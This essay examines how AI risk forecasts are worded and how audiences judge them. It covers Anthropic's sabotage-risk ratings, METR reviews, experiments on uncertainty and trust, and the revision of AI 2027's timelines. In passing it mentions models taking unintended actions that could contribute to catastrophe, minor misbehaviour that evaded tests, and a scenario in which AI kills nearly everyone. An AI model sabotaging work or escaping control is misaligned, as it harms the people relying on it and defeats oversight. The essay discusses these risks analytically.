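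### Anthropic's "very low but not negligible"

Anthropic's risk reports use words to describe a much narrower danger, that one of its models might act on aims its makers did not intend and so contribute to a catastrophe. The wording has varied. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the first report, described the risk as "very low, but not fully negligible". The report itself (Anthropic, 2025) used "very low, but not completely negligible". By February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible".

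Taken literally, "not fully negligible" describes a risk that is almost negligible, while "not negligible" describes one large enough to matter. The change from the first phrase to the second might mean that Anthropic had become slightly more worried, or that someone had edited the sentence for style. The nonprofit evaluator METR had already dropped "fully" when it described the first report in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). It explained the phrase by quoting Anthropic's statement that the models "do not pose a significant risk", which defines one verbal term by another.

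Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reported Anthropic's February rating of misalignment risk as "low, but not negligible", omitting the "very" before "low". When Anthropic raised the rating to "low" six months later, anyone who had relied on the Axios article could have concluded that the rating had not changed.

Anthropic describes the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 will help cause a catastrophe as "very low but not negligible," and only the "very low" part can later look wrong. If the model does help cause a catastrophe, people will say the risk was obviously not very low, and Anthropic will be able to answer that it never called the risk negligible. If there is no catastrophe, both parts of the description will look right.

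Smaller events can test the rating sooner. In its review of the February report, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but said it would have been less confident if the model had not been in public use for weeks without a major incident. By that reasoning, a serious incident should have made METR less sure of the rating even if nobody was hurt. In a summary of the same review, METR (2026) noted minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's tests had missed, and suspected there might be more. Each further discovery of that kind would weaken the case for the "very low" rating.

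A reviewer can also dispute the rating without waiting for any event. Anthropic separately called the catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development "very low". METR reviewed that argument and wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." This criticism concerns the reasoning, so it would apply even if the risk is very low.

Evan Hubinger, an internal reviewer of the first report, later put the risk of AI killing everyone within a decade at over 10%. The report and his estimate can both be right, because the report covered the models Anthropic had deployed by the summer of 2025, while his estimate covers every AI system that anyone builds over ten years. If 20 successive models each carried an independent risk of 0.5%, which many people would call "very low", the total risk would be about 9.5%. A reader who missed this difference in scope might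 suspect that Hubinger had changed his mind or that the company had played down the danger.

### The International AI Safety Report

The second International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026, gave no probability of its own for loss of control. It described experts as divided over how likely this is, and judged that AI systems at the time lacked the necessary abilities but were improving in relevant ways. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio chaired the report, which had contributions from more than 100 experts and the backing of over 30 countries.

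These claims describe the state of knowledge in early 2026, so later events can hardly contradict them. It will still be true that the abilities were improving and that some experts doubted AI would escape human control, whether a system built in 2030 permanently escapes or none ever does. The judgment about current systems is easier to disprove, because a system from early 2026 could permanently escape control. The description of expert opinion could also be disproved, but only by a survey from that time showing broad agreement.

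The writers are therefore unlikely to lose much credibility over what they said about loss of control, whatever happens. They are also unlikely to gain much, because readers who want to know whether to expect a catastrophe learn mainly that specialists disagree.

### Reassurance before the L'Aquila earthquake

Most statements in the AI risk debate are warnings, but verbal reassurance can also fail. On 31 March 2009, a government commission on major risks met in the Italian city of L'Aquila to discuss months of small tremors that had alarmed residents. The scientists at the meeting thought a large earthquake was unlikely in the short term but said they could not rule one out.

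In a television interview recorded before the meeting, Bernardo De Bernardinis, the deputy head of Italy's civil protection agency, gave the public a more comforting message, saying that scientists saw no danger because the tremors were releasing energy. This reasoning was wrong, since small tremors do not make a large earthquake less likely. When the interviewer suggested that people could relax with a glass of wine, De Bernardinis agreed.

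A magnitude 6.3 earthquake struck early on 6 April and killed 309 people. Relatives later testified that some victims would normally have gone outside after a tremor but had stayed indoors because of the reassurance. In 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. An appeal court acquitted the scientists in 2014 and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, and Italy's highest court upheld both decisions in 2015.

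The scientists' judgment was defensible as a probability, because most swarms of small tremors end without a large earthquake. They were still convicted of manslaughter, over a message stronger than anything they had concluded at the meeting, and it took them more than two years after the first verdict to clear their names. Their caution may have helped them, since the only conviction that survived was that of the man who had offered plain reassurance.

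A number might have helped the residents more than the scientists. A statement such as "About a 1% chance this week, far higher than usual" (the 1% is only illustrative) would have been harder to turn into "no danger", and a family could have used it to decide where to sleep. A company that calls the risk from its AI "very low" is taking a similar chance, particularly if journalists or officials repeat the reassurance and leave out "but not negligible". But one trial after one disaster can't show how audiences usually react, and an AI company's customers may be more or less forgiving than an appeal court.

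### Does vagueness protect the speaker?

Forecasters tend to prefer words, while the people who receive their forecasts tend to prefer numbers. Mandel and Irwin mention one possible explanation, that forecasters may want their judgments to be harder to check. For example, a researcher who warned of "a serious risk" can later say they meant 2% if a decade passes quietly, or 50% if there is a disaster.

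Collins and Mandel found that "unlikely" did better than a number only when the event did not happen. If vagueness in itself protected a speaker, "unlikely" should also have done better when the event happened, so the experiments don't support that idea. They suggest that the word's direction, toward the event not happening, mattered more than its vagueness.

A vague warning such as "AI could kill us all" draws attention to the disaster, so after a decade without one it should look as alarmist as "a 10% chance" does. It may look even more alarmist, because the speaker can't show that they considered survival nine times as likely. None of these experiments tested a warning with no probability at all, or let the adviser explain afterwards what "unlikely" had meant, which is when vagueness ought to be most useful.

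Vague warnings also make it harder to earn credit for foresight. Suppose an AI-enabled cyberattack does enormous damage in 2031. A researcher who gave such an attack a 30% chance in 2026 can show that they did better than a colleague who gave it 3%. If the researcher had only called it "a serious risk", they couldn't show this, because the colleague might have used the same words.

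## Whether admitting uncertainty costs or protects trust

Warning of "a serious risk" from AI is vague, but it doesn't admit uncertainty the way "I don't know how large the risk is" does. Experts often avoid admitting uncertainty because they expect it to make them look incompetent. But it could help them later, because an expert who has said that a figure might be wrong has less to explain if it is.

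### The cost at publication

Van der Bles and colleagues ran five experiments, with 5,780 participants in all, on how people react to uncertainty in published figures. In the first, some participants read only that the true figure could be "somewhat higher or lower", while others saw a numerical range, for example that 1,484,000 people in the UK were unemployed, "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000". The range had no significant effect on trust in either the number or the writers.

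In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and others made the same comparison with 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants read that about 17% of people aged 70–80 who caught the virus needed hospital care. Some also saw a range of 10–34%, and others read that the percentage could be somewhat higher or lower.

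The table shows how much each way of expressing uncertainty changed trust, in standard deviations, compared with giving the number alone. The first two rows combine the four online experiments by van der Bles and colleagues.

| Experiments | Form of uncertainty | Trust in the number | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| van der Bles and colleagues | Range | −0.15 | −0.03 (not significant) |
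| van der Bles and colleagues | Bare statement | −0.55 | −0.21 |
| Kerr and colleagues, 12 countries | Range | −0.11 | Not significant |
| Kerr and colleagues, 12 countries | Bare statement | −0.19 | −0.09 |

A drop of 0.55 means that about 71% of the people who saw the number alone trusted it more than the average reader of a bare statement did. For trust in the source, the drop of 0.21 corresponds to about 58%.

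Some loss of trust in the number makes sense, because a reader who took 1,484,000 for an exact count has learned that it isn't one. Van der Bles and colleagues suspect that a range reduces trust less than a bare statement that the number is uncertain, because the range's precision makes the admission look less like incompetence.

The amount of uncertainty mattered less than its form. In the second experiment, the researchers halved or doubled the width of the range for some participants, and for others changed "somewhat" to "slightly" or "a lot". Participants thought the number was about equally uncertain whichever version they saw, perhaps because they couldn't tell what counts as a wide range for unemployment. People may also be unable to tell whether 10–25% is a wide range for the risk of an AI catastrophe.

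In the fifth experiment, the BBC News website showed its readers different versions of a real article. Some read that unemployment had risen to 3.9%, some read "an estimated 3.9%", and some saw a range of 3.7–4.1% as well. The 1,531 people who answered questions afterwards found the figure less certain when it came with a range, but they trusted it and the statisticians behind it just as much. "Estimated" alone had no significant effect on any measure. The online experiments had given the same result, so a single hedging word may not reduce trust because people hardly notice it. If so, the "maybe" in Dario Amodei's "maybe 10% or 20%" probably didn't hurt his credibility in 2023 and won't do much to protect it later.

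### Two reviews of the evidence

Most other experiments have also found that admitting uncertainty reduces trust little or not at all. Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, combined 28 studies and found no overall effect on trust in the source. Individually, 23 of the 28 studies found no effect.

*A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) combined 43 articles and found that the effect of admitting uncertainty depends slightly on the kind of uncertainty. The descriptions in the table follow *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* (Gretton and Mastroianni, 2025), which uses nearly the same three kinds.

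| Kind of uncertainty | AI example | Effect on credibility | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic (a gap in knowledge) | Nobody knows how to align superintelligence | +0.09 | Not significant |
| Consensus (experts or data disagree) | Superforecasters say 0.38% and AI experts say 3% | Not significant | −0.12 |
| Technical (a margin of error or range) | "10–25%" | Not significant | −0.15 |

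These effects are tiny. With the largest, −0.15, the average person who heard about uncertainty is less favourable than about 56% of people who heard nothing about it, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

Disagreement can sometimes do more harm. Gretton and Mastroianni describe a study where people read conflicting messages about whether red meat causes cancer. Trust in scientists fell most when researchers or findings contradicted each other, and less when a single source changed its guidance. An AI researcher who raises a risk estimate from 10% to 20% may therefore damage the field's reputation less than two researchers who give those figures on the same day.

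An average effect near zero can also hide opposite reactions. *What Affects Perceived Trustworthiness of Online Medical Information* cites a study in which 66% of participants thought a source was more honest if it discussed the uncertainty in its numbers. Decision Research's *Communicating Uncertainty* reports more negative reactions from its own studies. Some people took uncertainty as a sign of incompetence, because "scientists are supposed to know the answers", and others took it as a lie that served the scientists and their employers. Anyone who works at an AI company is obviously open to the second suspicion.

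### Problems with the experiments

Dries and colleagues found fault with many of the studies they reviewed. Measuring the effect of admitting uncertainty requires a comparison text that expresses none, but according to Reporterzy.info's *How to reliably report uncertain data* (2026), 18 of the 28 comparison texts included words such as "about" or "maybe". Nine studies also changed something unrelated, such as how complex the text was. Only seven had no major fault of this kind, and they showed no overall effect either.

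The large experiments on unemployment and COVID-19 also lacked a version with no hint of uncertainty. In the first experiment by van der Bles and colleagues, even the plain version gave "an estimated" number of unemployed people, and every participant in the 12-country study read "about 17%". This probably had little effect on the results, since readers hardly notice such words.

Comparison texts also differed in whether they expressed certainty or just left uncertainty out. An AI forecaster, for example, could say "I'm certain the risk is 10%" or "The risk is 10%". An audience might prefer an openly unsure speaker to one who makes the first statement but not to one who makes the second, so studies that use different comparisons don't measure the same effect.

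Nearly all the communicators were fictional. Researchers invented the text in 27 of the 28 studies and named no specific author in 15. In nearly every study, they measured trust almost immediately. Real audiences often know who is speaking, and that can change how they take an admission of uncertainty. Gretton and Mastroianni describe research on an acne medicine's side effects in which a messenger who gave a range seemed less credible than one who gave a single figure. When the range was fairly narrow, a pharmaceutical company still lost credibility but a local clinic did not. By analogy, a university researcher who says "10–15%" would probably lose less credibility than an executive whose company sells AI.

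### When a reassurance proves wrong

To test whether admitting uncertainty early helps later, researchers have to study a speaker who turns out to be wrong. In *When evidence changes*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2024) gave 800 people a statement from an invented public health authority saying that a new COVID-19 vaccine was not linked to inflammation of the heart muscle. The authority either expressed no uncertainty, admitted uncertainty without giving a reason, attributed it to the small number of people vaccinated so far, or attributed it to incomplete data on patients.

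Participants rated how trustworthy the authority was, learned that new data did show a link, and rated it again. The authority lost less trust if it had admitted uncertainty at the start. Explaining the uncertainty did not appear to harm trust.

Charlotte Dries, who led the study, warned in Undark's *Uncertainty, Science, and Public Health Communication* (2024) that the study had "a very artificial setup". The participants were mostly young and well educated. She thought it was reasonable to think that more openness would have preserved some trust during the real pandemic, but said her study could not show this.

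Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022) found the same pattern with numbers in a British experiment, reported in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*. They asked 328 people to imagine a government representative announcing a COVID-19 vaccine. Half read, "I can confirm that the vaccine is 60% effective." The rest read that it was "between 50% and 70% effective", that the data did not allow a more precise estimate, and that there might be things "we don't know yet". Everyone then learned that the best research put effectiveness nearer to 40%.

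The two groups trusted the representative equally at first. After the bad news, trust fell in both groups, but it ended up 0.34 standard deviations lower in the group that had read the confident version. That group's intention to get vaccinated also fell further.

The true figure of 40% was outside the range too, so the range did not protect trust in the representative by being correct. It was closer, though, as 40% is 10 points below the bottom of the range and 20 points below the single figure. But participants in the uncertain group also read an explanation, several caveats and the word "hopefully", while the confident group read that the vaccine would "significantly drive down" infections. Batteux and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say which of these differences mattered. The confident representative may have lost trust simply for overclaiming, in which case someone who said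 "60%" without the confidence might have kept as much trust as someone who gave a range.

A rough calculation shows when admitting uncertainty raises trust on average. If a bare statement of uncertainty lowers trust in a source by 0.21 standard deviations while the original claim stands, but keeps trust 0.34 higher if new evidence contradicts the claim, it raises trust on average when the chance of contradiction is above 0.21 / (0.21 + 0.34), or 38%. For a range that lowers trust by 0.03 and has the same benefit after a contradiction, the threshold is 8%. The figures come from experiments with different texts and topics, so the percentages are only illustrative, but they suggest that a range is worth adding even to a claim that will probably hold up.

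Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns, in *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty*, look at the same trade-off in politics, where leaders tend to make confident predictions. They suggest that the public will react less harshly to a worse-than-expected outcome if leaders have admitted beforehand that it may happen. Gretton and Mastroianni count this study among those suggesting that expressing uncertainty early makes bad news easier to accept.

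In both vaccine experiments, someone offered reassurance and the news then got worse. The closest match in AI is a company that calls the risk from its model "very low". In August 2026, Anthropic gave a rating but added that it was "less confident" than before about one unreleased model. The vaccine results suggest that if that model later does something alarming, Anthropic will lose less trust than if it had given only the rating. The results are much weaker evidence about a researcher who warns of a catastrophe that never comes.

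### Repeated false alarms

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, tested warnings that fail in this second way. Over a series of trials, participants decided whether to salt a town's roads before a cold night or risk leaving them untreated. They had a forecast of the overnight low temperature and advice from a computer aid. The aid gave a false alarm when it recommended salting roads that would not have frozen.

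InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* describes an experiment on weather decisions in which 354 people took part. Those who had experienced more false alarms became less willing to follow the advice. The effect was moderate, and the researchers knew of no earlier controlled experiment on weather decisions that had found such an effect. A press release on PR Newswire (2015) says that people are more likely to trust and comply with a warning if it includes a probability.

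A yes-or-no warning can look mistaken even when it was good advice. If an icy road costs ten times as much as the salt, salting is worthwhile whenever the chance of ice is above 10%. On nights when the chance is just above 10%, an adviser who says "salt the roads" will give about nine false alarms for every icy night. An adviser who says "there's an 11% chance of ice, so salt the roads" tells listeners to expect those false alarms.

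Outside the laboratory, repeated alarms can lead people to stop responding. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* describes Carnation, a town in Washington State whose evacuation alarm kept going off by mistake. Each time, the mayor drove up to the evacuation site to wait for residents, and eventually found that "nobody's coming up". One resident said she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real, though she knew this was probably the wrong decision.

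False alarms do not always end this way. In 1976 the authorities on Guadeloupe evacuated people living near the volcano La Soufrière, but the large eruption they feared never came. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* (2026) cites a later judgment that the evacuation was justified, and contrasts it with the lasting criticism that followed several eruptions that came without adequate warning. The paper argues that compliance falls most when people treat alerts as yes-or-no predictions, and suggests presenting alerts as signs of raised risk.

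AI researchers who give several warnings should expect most of them to look like false alarms. If a researcher gives a 10% chance to each of five unrelated disasters and is right about the probabilities, there is a 59% chance that none happens. The road-salting result suggests that the researcher will keep more trust if they attach "10%" to each warning than if they give five warnings without probabilities.

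This need not contradict Collins and Mandel, who found that when an event did not happen, an adviser who had given a low percentage did worse than one who had said "unlikely". Those advisers were not warning anyone. "Unlikely" draws attention to the chance that the event won't happen, whereas a plain warning draws attention to the chance that it will. If the event does not happen, a forecaster who said "10%" may therefore do worse than one who said "unlikely" but better than one who said "AI could kill us all". No experiment has compared all three.

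People in the road-salting task also made many decisions and could learn from experience how often forecasts with a given probability came true. People who hear extinction forecasts can't learn this way, so stating a probability may do less to protect trust in the forecaster.

### Audiences who already have a view

Some listeners welcome an admission of uncertainty because they already doubted the claim. *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency* (Dries, McDowell and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on two subjects that divide Americans. In the first study, 601 people rated how safe they thought COVID-19 vaccines were, then read a statement from an unnamed scientific institute. The statement reported either that the vaccines were linked to Bell's palsy, a paralysis of the face, or that they were not. In half of the statements, the institute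 also admitted that its evidence was uncertain and gave a reason.

Without the admission, people trusted the institute more when its finding matched what they already believed. The admission weakened this link by raising trust among people whose beliefs clashed with the finding and lowering it among people whose beliefs closely matched it. It made no significant difference to the trust of those in the middle.

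A second study, with 1,001 people, repeated this with claims that hurricanes had or had not become more frequent in the United States since 1900. This time, the link between people's beliefs and their trust in the institute almost disappeared when the institute admitted uncertainty. For each rise of one standard deviation in how well the finding fitted a person's beliefs, trust was 0.46 higher when the institute admitted no uncertainty, but only about 0.05 higher when it admitted some. People on both sides reacted in the same way. For example, those who thought extreme weather had increased trusted the institute more when it hedged a finding of "no increase", and less when it hedged a finding of "an increase".

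Views on AI risk are similarly divided. Suppose a researcher says that the chance of extinction from AI is 10%, then adds that the evidence is thin. If the finding carries over, this caveat should raise trust in the researcher among listeners who consider extinction by AI absurd and lower it among those who already expect a disaster. The pattern would be reversed for a company that calls its model safe, and a caveat would help most with people who are already worried.

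Gaining sceptics' trust does not necessarily change their minds. Dries and colleagues found that expressing uncertainty had small effects on what people believed afterwards, and these did not match the changes in trust. When the institute hedged its report that hurricanes had increased, people were slightly less likely to believe in the increase, whatever they had thought before. An AI researcher who stresses that the evidence is thin might therefore win some respect from sceptics while making everyone a little less concerned.

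An earlier experiment gives some reason for doubt. Van der Bles and colleagues showed 1,050 people in the UK uncertain migration figures, and reactions to the uncertainty did not depend on attitudes to migrants. Dries and colleagues suggest the text may not have been controversial enough, since a net migration figure hardly contradicts anyone's opinion. "A 10% chance that AI kills everyone" contradicts many people's opinions, so it is probably more like the vaccine and hurricane statements.

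The institute's anonymity is a bigger obstacle to applying the result to AI. Dries and colleagues deliberately left out the name because Americans' trust in particular institutes depends partly on their politics. The researchers are confident about the finding only where people have no strong opinion of the source. Someone who already believes that Anthropic exaggerates the danger to attract investors may think its caveats serve the same purpose.

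### From measured facts to guesses

Someone could in principle count the unemployed people in Britain or the tigers in India. The uncertainty in those figures comes from imperfect measurement, and a range shows roughly how large the error could be. A 10% chance of extinction can't be measured in a comparable way. Van der Bles and colleagues chose to study facts about the past and present, and acknowledge that people may find uncertainty about the future harder to deal with.

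In a second study, with 2,309 people in the UK, Kerr and colleagues compared trust in estimates about the past and the future. Some participants read that about 555 people a day had died of COVID-19 in the past week, and others that about 591 a day were expected to die in the coming week. Some also saw a range, which was 439–698 for the past week and 371–1,081 for the coming week. Among people who saw the number alone or with a range, those given the forecast thought it less certain than those given the estimate for the past week did, but they did not trust it less. Adding the range had no significant effect on trust in the number or the source for either period. Saying that the number was uncertain without giving a range again reduced trust in the number, by 0.25 standard deviations, but not trust in the source.

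The evidence is mixed. Kerr and colleagues cite another COVID-19 experiment in which people expressed less trust in scientists when a forecast of deaths was given as a range. Even a forecast of next week's deaths rests on weeks of data about the same disease, and anyone can check it within days.

Sea-level forecasts are a little more like AI forecasts, because they reach further ahead and depend on what people do. Stanford University (2019) reports that when scientists gave a best case and a worst case alongside their most likely estimate, the share of people who said they trusted scientists highly was 7.9 percentage points larger. *Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists' predictions* reports that trust declined among participants who then read that storms could make the damage worse and that nobody could predict its full extent. People seem to accept uncertainty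 more easily when scientists can put limits on it.

AI forecasters can give a range, such as "10–25%", but they have little basis for choosing its endpoints. An honest forecaster would have to add that the true risk might lie outside the range, and that caveat is closer to the statement that reduced trust in the sea-level study.

Admitting that the evidence is weak also seems to reduce trust more than giving a range does. *The effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making* covers experiments with 6,489 people. Participants trusted information less if they read that the evidence behind it was of low or uncertain quality, and giving a reason did not change this. In a German study that Gretton and Mastroianni describe, a scientist estimated how common long COVID is, then called the estimate "of limited significance". People trusted that scientist less than one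 who did not hedge, but the hedging did not affect their ratings of the scientist's competence and integrity.

These results strengthen the case that Geoffrey Hinton loses more credibility by calling his estimate a "wild guess" than by giving a range. However, no experiment has tested the two together, and his reputation may let him say things that would discredit an unknown scientist.

Admitting uncertainty is also less sure to protect trust later when the estimate is a guess. In both vaccine experiments, new data replaced the original claim within minutes, and participants could see that the speaker had allowed for this. No measurement will ever replace "10%" with a correct probability of extinction. Forecasts of dates, such as those in the scenario *AI 2027*, are easier to compare with events, so admitting uncertainty early is more likely to help there.

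Dries wants experts to admit what they don't know even when it makes people trust them less. "The aim shouldn't be to maintain trust in science, but rather to be trustworthy," she told Undark. Drawing on the philosopher Onora O'Neill, she recommends that experts admit uncertainty in a way people can understand, use and check. "This is a wild guess" is easy to understand but gives a listener little to use or check. A researcher could instead say, "About 10%, mainly because nobody has a plan for aligning superintelligence, and I would halve it if someone found a good one." Listeners could then check whether anyone has found such a plan and, if so, whether the researcher has lowered the estimate.

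The best-known forecasters have repeated their caveats for years, but Gretton and Mastroianni know of no research on whether repeatedly admitting uncertainty affects trust over time. Listeners might come to see the caveats as a sign of honesty, or they might wonder why the expert is still guessing after so many years.

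## Forecast dates and their revision

If a researcher says that AI will outperform every human programmer by the end of 2027, anyone can check on 1 January 2028 whether it has. A single outcome can therefore refute a dated forecast, but not a probability such as 20%.

Many dated forecasts don't include a probability. Anthropic has predicted that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI that matches top experts at nearly all mental work, will exist by early 2027. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from Redwood Research, pointed out that some of the company's statements suggest a probability above 50% ("we expect") and others do not. Listeners therefore have to guess how wrong the forecast would be if AGI did not exist by then.

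### Modal and median years

A forecaster who is unsure when AGI will arrive can spread 100% across the possible years. Suppose someone did so in 2025 as follows.

| AGI arrives in | Probability | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5% | 5% |
| 2027 | 18% | 23% |
| 2028 | 14% | 37% |
| 2029 | 10% | 47% |
| 2030 | 8% | 55% |
| 2031–2035 | 20% (4% a year) | 75% |
| After 2035, or never | 25% | 100% |

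The *modal year*, the most likely one for AGI to arrive, is 2027. The *median year*, by which AGI is as likely as not to have arrived, is 2030. The forecaster could truthfully say both "2027 is the most likely year" and "AGI probably won't arrive before 2030". A reporter who heard the first statement in spring and the second in autumn might announce a three-year delay, although the forecaster had not changed their mind.

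Forecasts of AGI are often lopsided, with a peak in the near future and a long tail. The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that published *AI 2027*, gave one reason for the tail in a reply to a reader. It expects computing power and the number of human researchers to grow more slowly in later years, so if AGI doesn't come soon, it could arrive at almost any time over a long period.

The median also moves later just because time passes. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2027, the forecaster in the example must drop the 23% assigned to 2026 and 2027 and scale up the remaining probabilities. The modal year becomes 2028 and the median becomes 2032, without any new theory or evidence beyond AGI's absence. Anyone who compared the old modal year (2027) with the new median (2032) would see a five-year delay, although the median moved by two years and the modal year by one.

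The forecaster should lose little credibility if AGI doesn't arrive in the year they considered most likely. Suppose a rival gives AGI a 2% chance of arriving in each of the next 50 years, and a listener starts out equally confident in both forecasters. The listener's confidence in the first forecaster should fall from 50% to about 45% if 2027 ends without AGI, and rise to 90% if AGI arrives that year. That confidence should fall much further only after a longer wait, reaching 24% if AGI still hasn't arrived by the end of 2035.

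### How people judge a range afterwards

Audiences do not seem to judge ranges this way. In *The boundary effect*, Teigen, Løhre and Hohle (2018) gave 248 Americans two forecasts of how far a flood would spread. One geologist gave a 50% probability that the water would extend 4–7 km, and another gave a 90% probability of 2–9 km. One person could consistently hold both views. Participants then learned that the water had reached 2, 3, 8 or 9 km, depending on their group. All four distances are outside the narrow range, but 3 and 8 km are inside the wide range, and 2 and 9 km are on its edges.

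People rated the wide forecast 6.06 on average and the narrow one 3.17, on a scale from 1 (completely wrong) to 7 (completely right), even though the geologist who gave the narrow range had expected the water to stop outside it half the time. They judged near misses a little less harshly than large ones, but they rated the wide forecast highly even when the water stopped exactly at its edge.

In another of the experiments, 170 Norwegian students each read a forecast of 2–8 km with 5 km as the most likely distance, or 5–7 km with 6 km as the most likely, and then learned that the water had reached 8 km. The wide forecast was rated as more correct than the narrow one, even though its central estimate was further off. Telling some students that the wide range was 90% likely and the narrow one 70% likely made no difference, and the gap in ratings was larger among the more numerate students.

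Ratings of the forecasters themselves followed the same pattern. Another 180 students read that one hydrologist expected a lake to rise by 40 cm and another expected 20–60 cm. They then rated both on expertise and on how much they would trust their future forecasts. The hydrologist who gave the range was rated about the same whether the lake rose by 40, 50 or 60 cm, and lower if it rose by 70. Correctness ratings for the one who said 40 cm fell with every extra 10 cm. Across all four outcomes combined, neither hydrologist was rated higher on expertise and trust, so the range helped only when the outcome was away from its midpoint but still inside it.

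These experiments were about distances and water levels, so applying them to dates is an inference. But a date range also has boundaries, and the forecaster can choose them fairly freely. In the example above, AGI has a 50% chance of arriving in 2027–2030 and a 52% chance of arriving in 2028–2035. Both ranges honestly summarize the same beliefs, though the second leaves out the most likely year. If AGI arrives in 2033, the boundary effect suggests that people will say a forecaster who gave the first range was wrong and one who gave the second was right.

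People judge a forecast more leniently when it says what "can" happen. Given an official forecast that a lake would rise 20–60 cm, 195 students filled in how far it "can" rise, and most wrote 60 cm. They still thought that statement fairly correct when the lake rose by 70 cm. If AGI arrived later than 2027, "AGI could arrive in 2027" would presumably also seem less wrong than "AGI will most likely arrive in 2027", though it tells listeners much less.

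### The appeal of a narrow range beforehand

A wide range is safer once the outcome is known, but it can make a forecaster look less sure beforehand. In a lava experiment by Teigen and colleagues, 88% of participants thought a geologist who predicted 25–35 km was more certain than one who predicted 5–55 km, and 87% thought the first used more advanced models. In the flood study, the wide range came with a 90% probability and the narrow one with 50%, and 87% thought the geologist who gave the wide range was more certain. Stating the probability therefore changed who seemed confident, but it did not improve how people judged the narrow forecast after the flood.

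Løhre, Juanchich and colleagues (2019), in *Climate scientists' wide prediction intervals are more likely but perceived to be less certain*, studied the same trade-off with forecasts that reach decades ahead. In five experiments with 923 people, participants read forecasts from two teams of scientists. For example, one team predicted that temperatures would rise by 1.1–6.4°C by the end of the century, and the other predicted 2.2–5.4°C. The wide range contains the whole narrow range, so it is at least as likely to be right. But only about 40% of participants chose the wide forecast when asked which was more certain to be correct, and most chose the narrow one when asked which "conveys" more certainty. Across the experiments that also allowed a neutral or middle answer, 45% of participants treated the narrow range as more certain and 26% the wide one.

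The effect on perceived expertise was smaller. In one experiment, people compared the two teams on trustworthiness, knowledge, models and competence, using a scale from 1 (definitely the team with the wide range) to 5 (definitely the team with the narrow range), with 3 meaning neither. The average was 3.50 among people who had just considered which forecast conveyed more certainty, and 3.29 among those who had considered which was more likely to be correct. A forecaster who names a narrow range of years may therefore gain a little authority at first but lose much more if the event comes a year late.

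### The publication of *AI 2027*

The narrowest date range that AI forecasters normally use is a single year. The best-known recent example is *AI 2027*, a story that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published on 3 April 2025. It gives dates for the steps by which a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its own research and builds superintelligence during 2027. In one ending, "slowdown", humanity survives, and in the other, "race", the AI kills nearly everyone in 2030.

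Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, already had a reputation as a forecaster because of *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario he wrote in 2021. In it, he predicted that AI models would reason in written steps and that governments would restrict exports of AI chips. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a reader who didn't see the scenario's date could take it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable" history of the following four years. OpenAI hired Kokotajlo about a year after he wrote the scenario.

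The foreword to *AI 2027* called the story the authors' "best guess" and "one of many possible futures", and said that their goal was "predictive accuracy". In April 2025, Kokotajlo's median year for AGI was 2028 and his co-author Eli Lifland's was 2031, both later than the story's 2027. They have since explained that 2027 was their modal year. It was also Kokotajlo's median when the team began drafting in January 2024, and stayed so until February 2025, two months before publication.

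Both men then moved their medians later, as the AI Futures Project's own record shows.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

In November 2025 Kokotajlo wrote that things seemed to be going "somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario". The same month, the team added a note to the foreword explaining that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were "somewhat longer". In December they published a new forecasting model and a website showing the dates it produced.

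### Reports of a withdrawn prediction

The press covered the new model in January 2026. Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, which carries the Guardian's report, says that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". eWeek's *Leading AI Doomsayer Rethinks the Timeline for Humanity's End* (2026) described the authors as "backpedaling". It reported dates of the early 2030s for autonomous AI research and 2034 for superintelligence, but also quoted Kokotajlo and mentioned that 2027 had never been a certainty. Inc.'s *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026) went furthest, saying that Kokotajlo had predicted the world would end in April 2027 and was now "going back" on it.

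The articles treated a revision as a failed prediction, even though 2027 was still a year away and no forecast date had passed. People in the vaccine experiments were more forgiving of sources who had admitted uncertainty before the evidence changed, but readers of these articles could credit the forecasters for admitting uncertainty only if the articles mentioned it.

The headlines also confused a forecast of when AI will reach a certain level with a forecast of whether it will destroy humanity. Someone can expect AGI later than before and still think it just as dangerous. A reader commenting on a copy of the authors' reply to the press asked how the authors' p(doom) had changed. One of the forecasters answered that bad news about governance "roughly cancels out" with good news about technical work.

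### The authors' reply

The authors published that reply on 27 January. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists what it calls substantial errors in articles by the Guardian, the Independent, Inc. and the Daily Mirror, and also faults the Washington Post. The authors made three complaints:

- Some articles implied that the team had been confident of a 2027 date.
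- Most of them compared the old modal year with a new figure of a different kind. This was either the date the model gave when every input was set to its median or, in the Post's case, Kokotajlo's new median.
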